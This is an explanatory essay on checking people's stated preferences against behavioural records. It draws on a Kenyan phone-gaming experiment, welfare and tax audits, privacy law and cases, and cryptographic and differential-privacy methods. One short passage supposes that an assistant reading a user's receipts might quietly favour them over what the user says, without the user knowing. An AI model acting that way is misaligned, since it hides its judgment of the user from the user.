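In theory, a record is useful if it is hard to fake, but designers rarely know how hard that is. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured this difficulty among 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how they used their phones. The researchers modelled it on apps that use such data to decide how much to lend.

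Such lenders already have to deal with staging. The paper quotes a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a day.

In the first stage of the experiment, the app offered people money each week to change one randomly chosen behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that moving a behaviour d units away from its natural level costs a person ½cd², where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Someone who earns b per unit then has a net gain of bd − ½cd², which is highest at d = b/c.

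For example, if a person is paid one cent per text, the estimated c of 0.035 implies 29 extra texts a week. The person earns 29 cents from them, spends about 14 cents' worth of time and airtime, and is about 14 cents better off.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
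| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 6.04 | 0.17 |
| Charging the phone | 9.39 | 0.11 |
| Adding a second to the average call | 3.1 million | Almost none |

The figure for charging comes from an online appendix in which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list the costs of 64 behaviours. People can send texts at almost no cost, but they need other people's cooperation to receive texts from more of them. Averages are also harder to change than counts, because one long call barely affects a week's average. A learner could use the same reasoning to choose records. If Ana wants the office heated on Saturdays, she can easily send messages saying that she plans to come in, but she would have to travel there to appear in the log of the building's front door.

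The individual estimates are uncertain. In the raw data, each extra cent paid per text led people to send 24.5 more texts, with a standard error of 16. The evidence that people respond to such payments at all is much stronger, because it combines many behaviours. The estimated cost of changing average call length is very high mainly because the experiment found almost no response, and the statistical method also pulls weak responses towards zero.

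Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9%, so asking about technical skill couldn't identify the best fakers.

Designers may need an experiment to learn how hard each behaviour is to fake, because people predict this poorly. When the researchers asked 171 people, including academics and research assistants, to predict how Kenyans would respond, the correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was only 0.30. The predictions implied that sending a text was nearly as hard to fake as making a call, but the experiment found that calls were about fourteen times as hard to fake.

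Even so, using poor guesses can be better than ignoring the problem. For predicting income, the researchers' model suggests that a rule based on the guesses would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement possible with measured costs. For predicting intelligence, it suggests that the guesses would have given no improvement. These are forecasts, because no participant faced a rule based on the guesses.

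### Publishing the rule

The second stage of the Kenyan experiment tested what happens when people know exactly which behaviour earns them money. Participants received offers such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were high earners. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and could use a calculator to work out how different behaviour would change their payment.

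The researchers compared two ways of choosing the formula. The standard method looked for the combination of behaviours that best predicted income in weeks without rewards. The other method anticipated staging. With a single behaviour, it chooses the weights a and b that minimise the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))²,

where y is the payment the person should get, x is their natural behaviour and b/c is the amount of staging that the weight b will cause. As with the heating allowance, the constant a can correct for staging that everyone does equally, but not for differences between people. The method therefore tends to put less weight on behaviours that some people can change much more easily than others.

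For income, the standard rule paid about 0.63 cents per call made and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The rule designed to anticipate staging kept most of the payment for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents, plus another 0.12 cents for texts in the evening. It also dropped a small payment for texts received.

The table shows how far payments typically were from what people should have received, across all the traits that the app tried to predict.

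| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that expects staging | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure therefore increased the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching at the same time to the rule that allowed for staging limited the increase to 9.3%. Both increases are measured against the standard rule's performance when it was secret. The rule that allowed for staging performed 11% worse when disclosed than when secret. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, gave the 9.3% figure as about 8%.

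Secrecy seems to have helped because people didn't know what to fake. When they couldn't see the formula, 38.5% of the measured changes in behaviour went in the direction that earned them more money, compared with 75.4% when they could. But the fraudster with 30 SIM cards shows that a determined person can uncover a secret rule, and the designer may not find out until the money has been lost.

The advantage of expecting staging is statistically clear only when the results for all the traits are combined. For income alone, the disclosed rules had errors of $3.68 and $3.48, a gap that chance could easily produce. Phone use explained less than 3% of the differences in income, so even with no staging, a rule based on it reduces the typical error by only about 1% compared with paying everybody the same amount.

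People also staged their behaviour less effectively than the researchers' model predicted. For the standard rule, once disclosed, the model predicted an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. For the other rule, the predicted error of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. Participants had little reason to practise, since payments averaged about $4 a week and each challenge lasted less than a week. Someone seeking a large loan, or years in a cooler office, might try harder.

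The app also never asked people to make a claim that it would compare with the record. It paid them according to their behaviour, so the experiment shows how reliable the record remains when people have a reason to fake it, but not whether checking claims against it would make them more honest.

### Televisions, home visits and tax returns

Some governments check what people say about themselves when money depends on the answer. In randomly chosen provinces, Indonesia's government added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census used to decide who was poor enough for benefits. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) studied the effect in *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*. As Björkegren and colleagues recount, the question led 16% of the households that would otherwise have reported a television in a follow-up survey not to report one.

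Television sales didn't fall, however. People seem to have kept buying televisions and stopped mentioning them, which makes sense if hiding a television from an interviewer is much easier than living without one. Households had no reason to stage their purchases, so the sales figures could show that people in some provinces were under-reporting. But the figures couldn't show which households were doing it, so they couldn't deter anybody. The under-reporting also faded in later surveys, which suggests that people misreport most when they have recently been reminded that an answer might matter.

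*Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program* (Martinelli and Parker, 2009) compares what applicants to the Mexican welfare programme Oportunidades said about their homes and possessions with what officials found when they visited. Despite the prospect of a visit, many applicants left out things they owned, and they did so more when the programme offered them larger benefits. If a visit only replaces a false answer with the true one, an applicant loses little by lying, just as Ana loses nothing if a learner that catches her only counts her at her true ideal. But the study doesn't show how many more people would have lied without the visits.

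Some applicants also claimed to own a few goods associated with social status that they didn't have, although this could only make them look less needy. Martinelli and Parker attribute this to embarrassment. Larger benefits made such claims less common, which suggests that applicants were weighing the embarrassment against the money.

The strongest evidence on audits comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

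The first audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. In the second year, people who had been audited or received a threatening letter declared more of this self-reported income. Neither the audits nor the letters affected how much third-party-reported income people declared.

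The authority chose at random whom to audit and whom to warn, so the increase in declared income is good evidence that checking reduces misreporting. The comparison between the two kinds of income is weaker evidence, because people were not randomly assigned to earn wages or run a business, and those willing to cheat may prefer work that gives them the chance. Still, the pattern is easy to explain. If an employer has already told the tax office what someone earned, a false figure is almost certain to be noticed, so the threat of an audit adds little.

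Whether checking reduces misreporting depends on the third party being reliable. Björkegren and colleagues cite Camacho and Conover's research on Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for benefits. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The paper also cites Niehaus and colleagues, who found that when the officials applying a rule can be corrupted, adding indicators of poverty can make benefits less well targeted, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

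Results from officials may not transfer directly to software. Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than to a person. An office learner might therefore be lied to more often than a manager who asked the same question, even before any checks or penalties are introduced.

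### From income to preferences

The Danish results apply best to the facts behind a preference, such as how many Saturdays Ana worked last winter. They suggest that she would rarely exaggerate the number if the learner could already check it against the building's door log, much as a tax office can check a tax return against an employer's report.

An employer's report is hard for a worker to change because it describes a payment that somebody else made. Even if the thermostat company supplies the record of Ana's temperature settings, it only shows what she chose to do, which she can stage. In this respect, the record is closer to the texts in the Kenyan experiment than to a Danish payslip.

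It is also difficult to tell whether a check on preferences has worked. In Denmark, by contrast, auditors could establish what people had earned and count how much they had hidden. Suppose that in an office of 100 people, ten lie about their ideal temperature, and another 15 are honest but have records that don't match their statements. If the learner announces a penalty and the number of mismatches falls from 25 to 15, the drop alone doesn't show whether the ten liars became honest.

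The ten liars may have become honest, or they may still be lying while ten of the honest people now state whatever their thermostat shows to avoid the penalty. For example, someone who prefers 20 degrees but keeps their home at 18 to save money might now tell the learner they prefer 18. In that case, false statements would have doubled from ten to 20, but the learner would have recorded the same fall in mismatches. A developer who measured success by counting mismatches would think the penalty had worked.

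An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning the preferences, as Puppe and Rollmann did in their budget experiment. A similar experiment could give each participant an ideal temperature and a record that is sometimes misleading, then penalise mismatches between statement and record in only some groups. The researchers would know every participant's true ideal, so they could count lies and see whether honest people changed their statements to fit a misleading record. They could also test staging by letting participants pay to alter the record.

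Such an experiment would show how people respond to the rules of a check, but not how well real thermostat readings reflect their tastes or whether they are embarrassed by what they want. The Mexican applicants who claimed goods they didn't own suggest that embarrassment matters. Someone who needs a warm office because of an illness might understate how warm they like it to avoid seeming difficult, and a check designed to catch people who exaggerate for their own benefit would miss this.

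Outside the laboratory, the closest substitute for the truth may be what people said before their answers could affect anything. The Kenyan researchers judged their rules mostly by what participants had said about themselves in an initial survey, when no reward depended on the answers. Similarly, a learner could ask new staff for their ideal temperature before it controls the heating, then measure how much their answers change once it does. But a changed answer could also reflect a change in taste, and staff who guess the purpose of the first survey have a reason to exaggerate in it.

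## What does the checking cost in privacy?

The learner needs only the temperature Ana usually chooses at home to test her stated ideal of 20 degrees. Her thermostat also logs the time of every change, so anyone who reads the log can see when she gets up, when she leaves for work and which week in August the flat was empty. They can also see if someone starts turning the dial up at eleven at night. A month in which the heating comes on well before dawn could mean that she has a new job, has a new baby or is observing Ramadan.

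Checking fewer people doesn't make the log smaller. A learner that ignores liars for 20 days needs to check only 4% of statements, but to compare those with a month of evenings, it needs access to that month's log for everyone it might pick. A week in a private room is less intrusive in this respect, because recording starts only after the learner has chosen someone.

### What ordinary records give away

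In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel analysed the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given the likes of one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time. People who liked a band or a snack probably did not think they were revealing their politics.

Language models can make similar guesses from plain text. *Beyond PII* (2025), whose title refers to personally identifiable information, explains that researchers had long tried to profile authors from their writing, and that language models make this more accurate and much easier to do at scale. In the best-known test, Robin Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time and within three guesses about 95%. People who had read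 the same profiles supplied the answers counted as correct, so the test shows that a model can match a careful reader, at about a hundredth of the cost. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

A single message may be enough to reveal private information. *InferPriv* (2026) tests assistants by giving a second model only an outgoing message and asking for up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. A guess counts as correct only if it names the attribute behind a visible request, such as one for transport or a particular meal, and not the request itself. For example, if Ana's assistant asked for a warmer office every other Thursday, a reader might suspect that she was having a course of medical treatment.

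*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that such leaks can also build up over repeated conversations. A value learner that spends years asking people what they want would collect a lot of material. Yet *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with indirect inference, and much of that predates large language models. The paper argues that privacy research concentrates too much on whether models memorise their training data.

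Reducing false alarms about honest people makes the privacy problem worse, because it often calls for more data about people's lives. The bank statements or work rota that would explain a misleading thermostat log also reveal things that the log doesn't.

### What assistants can already read

The most widely used assistants can read such records if their users let them. In January 2026 Google began to let some subscribers connect its assistant, Gemini, to their Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. The connection is off by default. Since April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations unless the user switches this off. It can also connect to calendars and mail, and the mailbox of anyone who shops online contains a fairly good record of their purchases. OpenAI's Atlas browser can remember details of the pages people visit if they agree.

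Both companies presented these features as a way to get more useful answers, not as a test of users' honesty. But an assistant with access to a person's words and behaviour may compare them anyway. If someone says they are saving for a house and their receipts show restaurant meals four nights a week, the assistant has to give more weight to one or the other, as Claude did in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, and the user may never know that it favoured the receipts.

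### Living with an observer

Exposure can harm people even if it doesn't change their behaviour. Ana may not want her manager to know that someone has moved in with her. People are also harmed when they avoid doing something harmless because a record of it might look bad.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compares traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much the US government was monitoring the internet. Views fell by nearly 30% after the revelations, and the long-term trend turned from growth to decline. Reading these articles was legal, and nobody had threatened to punish people for it. The study had no randomly chosen control group, so fading interest in the subject may explain part of the drop, but the timing makes surveillance a likely cause.

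Changing behaviour for privacy differs slightly from staging. Ana stages a cold home because she wants a cooler office. Someone whose illness requires a very warm home might turn the heating down just to keep the illness private, even if they don't care about the office temperature. A learner that assumed people change their behaviour only to influence its decisions would misread that record, and the person would be needlessly cold at home.

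People also need room to say one thing and do another while they are changing their minds. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a smart pantry that records a person choosing Doritos whenever they are available and infers a preference for them. The person may want to eat better but be giving in to habit. Suppose they tell the pantry to stop buying Doritos, then eat the last three bags that evening. Their behaviour contradicts their statement just when they most need the pantry to act on it.

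People whose preferences change can look dishonest for a while, even if they change their behaviour at once. Suppose Ana has always set the meeting room to 23 degrees. One morning she decides she prefers 20, tells the learner, and sets the dial to 20 from then on. If the learner averages her last 30 settings, the gap between her statement and her record starts at 3 degrees and shrinks by a tenth of a degree with each new setting. With the tolerance of 1.2 degrees calculated earlier, she will look dishonest until she has used the room 18 times, or for longer if she wavers.

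A learner could accept announced changes of mind without question, but then anyone who wanted to lie would announce one.

### Records out of their setting

Ana has already given her thermostat data to the thermostat's manufacturer, so it isn't obvious why giving it to her employer would be worse. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, the answer depends on whether the data flows by the norms of the setting in which Ana gave it. *Aggregation* lists five things that determine whether a flow is appropriate, and the table applies them to Ana.

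| | Running her heating | Checking her statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ana | The thermostat company |
| Subject | Ana and anyone who lives with her | The same people |
| Recipient | The thermostat company | The office learner and its operators |
| Type of data | Settings and times | Settings and times |
| Terms of use | To keep her home warm | To decide whether to believe her |

The data and the people they describe are the same, but the other three entries have changed. On this view, a flow can violate privacy even if the subject consented to it. This matters in an office because Ana may click "agree" only to avoid looking suspicious. The same log also records her partner's comings and goings without her partner's consent.

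The meeting-room dial raises fewer objections, because Ana sets it at work, in a room her employer heats. Tax offices collect far more sensitive information from employers, and most people accept this because it has long been a normal part of having a job. So under the theory, checking can be acceptable, depending on whether people would have expected this use of the record when they created it.

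Judging privacy by existing norms gives less guidance where those norms are still forming. People ask the same chatbot about a rash, a quarrel with their sister and a tax return, though different rules would apply if they asked a doctor, a friend or an accountant. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* notes that earlier research had shown that models can infer personal attributes, but not how users judge such inferences or when they find them intrusive. Norms can also be bad. Even if everybody had grown used to employers reading their thermostats, Ana would still have a reason to object.

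The EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains a similar idea. It generally forbids organisations to use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, and it lets them collect only what the purpose requires. Data about health, religion and sexuality get extra protection, which the EU's Court of Justice extended in 2022 to data that reveal such things indirectly. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to establish when an employer asks an employee for it. People also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A decision about an office's temperature is unlikely to qualify, but a decision to refuse someone a heating allowance might.

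### Two governments that checked

Governments have gone further than office managers in checking what people say about themselves, and the courts and the public have had time to respond. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from different agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The law allowed the system to use 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. The government used it in neighbourhoods that officials considered problem areas.

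In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but objected that the system was too opaque. The government had kept the risk model secret so that people couldn't adapt their behaviour to it, which meant that neither the court nor the people affected could verify how it worked. It also didn't automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The government didn't appeal.

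The UK's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 allows a narrower check. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can send a bank a notice describing signs that DWP may be paying someone the wrong amount. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) gives the example of savings above £16,000, the upper limit for Universal Credit. Which?, a consumer organisation, gives the example of someone who appears to have been abroad for more than four weeks while receiving Pension Credit. The bank searches the accounts that receive the benefit, and any others the same person holds there, and reports those that match.

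The safeguards are fairly detailed:

- DWP can't give the bank anyone's name, and the bank must not send details of transactions or sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. It can face a penalty if it does.
- DWP can't ask for data more than a year old, except for the date when an account most recently began to match.
- Before each notice, DWP has to record why it is necessary, proportionate and compatible with Article 8, and a senior civil servant has to approve it.
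- DWP staff make the decisions, and must consider everything relevant that they hold before they suspend or change a benefit.
- An independent reviewer reports every year, and the report goes to Parliament.

As a safeguard, DWP can't tell the bank who the claimants are, so the bank may report a landlord who receives a tenant's rent directly, or someone who manages a relative's benefits. If a claimant shares an account, the bank may send details of all the accounts that either holder has. DWP has to destroy any information that turns out to be irrelevant, but it will already have seen it.

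Sullivan, in *Benefits and banks*, an August 2026 article for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, finds other weaknesses. The code doesn't mention that account holders may be holding money in trust for someone else. If DWP suspends their payments, claimants can't appeal, although they can go to court or ask DWP to reconsider. The independent reviewer won't examine the ordinary procedures DWP uses to act on the banks' information, which is where Sullivan expects the problems to arise. If DWP decides to do nothing, the claimant will probably never learn that the bank reported them.

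The measure is now in use on a small scale. In an answer of 2 November 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister confirmed that DWP had issued its first notice as part of a trial, and said that DWP eventually expected to cover nearly everyone who receives Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance. According to a second answer published by UK Parliament a week later, the trial was still under way, the Act excludes the State Pension, and adding other benefits would need Parliament's approval.

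On the day of that second answer, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) reported that the chancellor, John Healey, had abandoned a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending* (Jeffery, 2026) attributes the plan to Healey's predecessor, Rachel Reeves. The plan was separate from the bank notices, which apply to accounts that already receive a benefit. Ministers have not announced an end to those notices.

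The savings from this are uncertain. The government has projected £1.2 billion over five years, or £240 million a year, which is about 2.5% of the £9.5 billion in benefit overpayments in 2024–25. DWP told UK Parliament that it can't yet divide the projected figure between fraud, claimants' mistakes and its own, so it doesn't know how much of the saving will come from misreports rather than other mismatches.

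The minister refused to name the first bank, partly because fraudsters might use operational details to get round the checks. The Dutch government had given much the same reason for hiding its risk model. The Kenyan phone experiment showed that this worry is justified, but secrecy also prevents people from finding out whether a check treats them fairly. The British measure is better than SyRI in this respect because it is based on published eligibility rules. A claimant can look up the £16,000 limit even if they don't know exactly what their bank is searching for. A learner that infers Ana's tastes from hundreds of features of her behaviour would be closer to SyRI.

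### Who has to submit

During a 2025 debate in the House of Lords, recorded by Westminster Brief, one speaker asked why the government would monitor the bank accounts of people on benefits but not those of members of Parliament, who had had their own expenses scandal. One answer is that DWP checks the conditions of payments it makes, but this still means that people who can do without such payments keep their bank balances private. Similarly, staff who can easily pay their own heating bills can decline a heating allowance, while those who need it will have to show their records.

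The burden can be unequal among claimants too. In an article on earlier fraud reviews, CPAG reports that the MP Kate Osamor had 29 constituents whose benefits DWP's Risk Review Team had suspended, all of them Bulgarian nationals. People who seek help from one MP aren't a representative sample, so this doesn't prove discrimination. The pattern still needs an explanation, but DWP said it was unable to report on nationality. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether a check mainly affects one group.

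DWP is also testing an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). Staff will still make all the decisions, but a review can be stressful even for someone who passes it. If the model selects one group more often, that group will bear more of the stress, even if the final decisions are fair. In an ICO response to the bank-account bill, the UK's Information Commissioner welcomed the naming of the benefits in the legislation itself and asked the government to keep reviewing whether the measure was proportionate. It would be worth doing the same for a model that selects claims for review.

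### What honest people gain

The privacy lost to checking should be weighed against the harm that misreporting does to other people. When Ana states 14 and gets the office to 20 degrees, her colleagues, who told the truth, are left too cold, and their combined loss rises from 2 to 18. If the learner doesn't check any records, it protects Ana's privacy but leaves her colleagues exposed to this loss. They might reasonably prefer a check that applied to all three of them.

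Checks can also help the people being observed. An error that DWP finds after a month leaves a claimant with a much smaller debt than one it finds after three years, and according to the code, DWP will also correct underpayments it discovers. Someone with an unusual but sincere preference may welcome a way to prove it, because otherwise a person who really likes an office at 14 degrees can't be told apart from Ana.

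Many people share their records willingly, like the music listeners who rated more songs when they expected personal recommendations. Sharing records for a playlist probably doesn't harm anyone else.

Staff who claim a heating allowance aren't really free to keep their bills private, because of an effect called unravelling, in which the more staff show their bills, the worse it looks to stay silent. Someone who is looking after a sick partner at home and doesn't want to hand over a log of their nights must then either give up most of the allowance or let the employer see how the illness is going.

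## Can statements be checked with less surveillance?

The person looking after a sick partner has to make that choice because the employer reads the whole log, although the employer only needs to know how much that person values warmth. A learner can find out less and still discourage lying, but it has to give something up.

### Asking only what the decision needs

The learner sometimes doesn't need a record of behaviour. If it sets the office temperature to the median of three stated ideals, nobody gains by lying, so it doesn't need to check Ana's thermostat log. It doesn't need everyone's exact ideal either. If Ana has stated 20 and her colleague Chloe 23, the learner only has to ask Ben whether his ideal is 23 or higher. If he says yes, the median is 23, and the learner never finds out whether his ideal is 23 or 26.

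*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) defines a *contextual privacy violation* as learning something about a person that made no difference to the decision, given what everyone else wanted. Ben's privacy isn't violated here, but Chloe's is, because the learner now knows that she doesn't prefer 25, and the office would have been at 23 even if she did. Questioning Chloe last would have protected her privacy but violated Ben's instead.

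Haupt and Hitzig proved that a learner who questions people one at a time can't avoid this if some of them could change the decision together but none could change it alone. Ben and Chloe could raise the median to 25 together, but neither could do it alone. The designer therefore has to decide whose privacy matters most, and question those people last.

Any change in anyone's ideal changes the average, so the learner needs to know all three ideals exactly. Averaging produces no violations only because none of that information is superfluous. The median needs less information and no records, but the office's total loss is 9 instead of 6.

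The learner can likewise open only the records that could affect the result, as in the Saturday vote, where it checked only decisive claims. Data that the learner never collects can't be used against people later. Haupt and Hitzig cite a lawsuit, *State of Texas v. Google*, which alleged that Google had encouraged advertisers to bid what an advert was worth to them and then used those bids to charge them more.

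### One bit from Ana's phone

When a check does require a record, the learner may not have to see the record itself. The tolerance check depends only on whether Ana's average home setting is within 3 degrees of her stated ideal. Her phone could work this out from the thermostat log and send the learner a yes or a no. But Ana controls the phone, and could make it send a yes whatever the log contains.

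One remedy is a *secure enclave*, a part of a processor that the rest of the device can't read or alter. The enclave runs the checking program and signs the answer with a key built into the chip. The signature also covers a fingerprint of the program, so the learner can tell that Ana hasn't replaced the program. The learner still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from several commercial enclaves.

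A *zero-knowledge proof* relies on mathematics instead of a special chip. Ana's phone proves that it holds a log that passes the test, and reveals nothing else about the log. In a simple version, the phone proves that it knows a secret number x without revealing x. Everyone can see y = gˣ, but y is calculated as the remainder after division by a huge prime number, so nobody can feasibly work out x from it.

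1. The phone picks a random number r and sends gʳ.
2. The learner tosses a coin and asks for either r or r + x.
3. The phone sends that number, and the learner checks it against gʳ or gʳ × y.

A phone that has x can always answer, but a phone without it can prepare for only one of the two questions, so it fails half the time and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds. The learner gets no information about x, because r and r + x each look like a random number on their own. Proofs about a whole thermostat log are more complex, but they also make the phone commit to something before the learner reveals what it will test.

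Neither method shows where the log came from. Ana could invent one, so the thermostat company has to sign the real log, and the check has to confirm the signature. The company still holds all her data. The methods also don't prevent staging, because the log would be a genuine record of staged behaviour.

People also have to believe that the protection works. Haupt and Hitzig mention a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that it encrypts messages end to end. Staff who distrust the phone check will behave as if their manager could read the log.

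Zero-knowledge proofs can protect the learner's secrets too. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) showed how a designer can fix a mechanism in advance without revealing it, and prove that it is incentive compatible. After people state their types, the designer announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the hidden mechanism. The traditional alternative is a trusted intermediary, who may leak the secret. When Goethe was selling the rights to a poem, he left his secret minimum price with his lawyer, who told it to the publisher.

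The proof can also cover random draws. A learner that had promised to check four statements in nine could prove to Ana that each statement had that chance of being checked. The guarantee assumes that certain computational problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that nobody involved has far more computing power than expected.

The Dutch government could perhaps have used such a method to hide SyRI's risk model from fraudsters while proving that it applied the same model to everyone. That might not have satisfied the court, since people still would not have known what counted against them. A proof of incentive compatibility also relies on an assumption about how often honest people's records look wrong, and cryptography can't establish how often that happens to someone like the night worker.

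### Sharing by choice

The learner could let people decide whether to share anything, but this can lead to unravelling, which better privacy technology can speed up. In the allowance example, people at €10, €20 and €30 stayed silent and received €20 when showing their bills was as unpleasant as losing €12. Suppose their phones can prove the value without showing the bills, and this is only as unpleasant as losing €1. People at €30 will disclose, because €29 is better than €20. The allowance for silence then falls to €15, so people at €20 disclose too. Only people at €10 are left silent, so the employer learns what warmth is worth to every member of staff, including those who could previously keep quiet, without seeing anyone's bills.

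Promising to treat people who don't share their logs exactly like everyone else would make sharing truly voluntary, but it would also remove the deterrent. Ana could state 14, decline to share her log, and get the office she wants, so deterrence requires some disadvantage for people who decline.

Suppose that, in the shared office, Ben and Chloe prove their statements, and the learner gives an unproven statement a weight of w, compared with 1 for a proven one. If Ana states 14 without proof, the office is at (14w + 46)/(w + 2) degrees. Proving her true preference of 20 would put it at 22 degrees, so w must be at most 1/4 for the false statement to leave her no better off. With a weight of 1/4, an honest Ana who states 20 but keeps her log private gets an office at 22.7 degrees, and her loss rises from 4 to 7.1. Giving proven statements extra weight instead of giving unproven ones less would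 have the same effect, because only relative weights affect an average.

### Adding noise to the answer

Several yes-or-no answers together can also reveal the exact value being checked. If Ana's home setting is a whole number of degrees from 14 to 26, four well-chosen questions are enough to identify it. Her phone could prevent this by sometimes giving the wrong answer on purpose.

*Differential privacy* measures how much protection comes from adding noise to a check's answers. A check is ε-differentially private if, for any statement, replacing a person's record with any other multiplies the probability of any answer by at most e^ε. At ε = 0, the record has no effect on the answer. At ε = 0.1, an answer can shift an observer's odds between two possible records by at most about 10%.

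This also limits how well the check can catch lies. Compare Ana, who states 14 but has a record of 20, with someone who states 14 truthfully and has a record of 14. The check flags Ana with probability q and the honest person with probability a. Only their records differ, so

q ≤ e^ε a and 1 − a ≤ e^ε(1 − q).

Under the first limit, the check can flag a lie at most e^ε times as often as a truthful statement, and under the second, a truthful statement can pass at most e^ε times as often as a lie. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that such limits on false alarms and missed detections, applied to every pair of records, are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains privacy risk in the same terms. The person making these errors is usually a snoop trying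 to work out somebody's data. A learner checking Ana's statement is also trying to infer something from her data, so noise that defeats the snoop also hampers the learner.

To see how much this matters in the office, assume that the learner checks every statement, drops those it flags for one day, and has the same false-alarm rate for all honest people. Honesty is then Ana's best choice if 9q ≥ 4 + 5a, the earlier condition for a check that makes mistakes. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, q must be at least 45%. The check therefore has to flag her lie 45 times as often as a truthful statement, which requires ε to be at least ln 45, or about 3.8. More privacy means more false alarms:

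| ε | Most that one answer can multiply the odds | Lowest share of honest statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 3.8 | 45 | 1% |

An ε of 3.8 gives weak protection. If an observer thought there was a one-in-ten chance that Ana had one record rather than another, a single answer could raise that chance to five in six.

The top row shows the most privacy compatible with deterrence. The condition for honesty can be rewritten as 1 − q ≤ (5/9)(1 − a), which means that a lie may pass at most five-ninths as often as the truth. Differential privacy requires a lie to pass at least 1/e^ε times as often as the truth. Both conditions can hold only if e^ε is at least 9/5, so ε must be at least ln(9/5), or about 0.59. At that lowest ε, both limits on q can be satisfied only if a is at least 5/14, or about 36%. The phone could achieve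 this by working out the right answer and then reversing it with probability 5/14.

These figures show the conflict for one lie and one penalty. They also make the check look better than it would be, because they include only mistakes caused by the noise. A longer penalty allows more noise. If the learner drops flagged people for 20 days, false alarms at ε = 1 fall from 21% to 2.2%, but the average extra loss to an honest Ana rises from about 1 to 2.2.

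Repeated checks weaken the guarantee. After k checks, the total ε can reach k times that of a single check, so 20 checks at ε = 1 could leave Ana with almost no protection. Kairouz and colleagues worked out exactly how fast privacy can deteriorate, and found that it deteriorates more slowly if people accept a small chance that the guarantee fails. Even then, a learner that makes decisions every day would quickly use up a reasonable limit on the total ε.

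### Rationing strong claims

A learner that makes many decisions for the same people may not need records of their behaviour, because it can instead limit how often each person makes a strong claim.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a room, and every morning the learner has to choose between her preferred temperature and his. For each of them, getting their way is worth 3 on half of all days and 1 on the rest, and Ana's high-value days are independent of Ben's. Favouring whoever cares more that day, and tossing a coin when they care equally, would produce an average benefit of 2.5 a day. But if the learner relies only on what they say, both will always claim the higher value. It then has to toss a coin every day, which reduces the average to 2.

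In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) proposed making people budget their claims, so that each claim comes up as often as the preference behind it. Over two days, Ana and Ben would each have to say "greatly" once and "little" once. If the first day matters greatly to Ana and the second matters little, she expects a benefit of 2.5 over the two days from saying so, and 1.5 from saying the opposite. Half the time, she and Ben say "greatly" on different days, and each gets the day they chose. Otherwise the learner tosses a coin for both days. The average benefit is 2.25 a day, so linking two decisions recovers half of the benefit lost to exaggeration.

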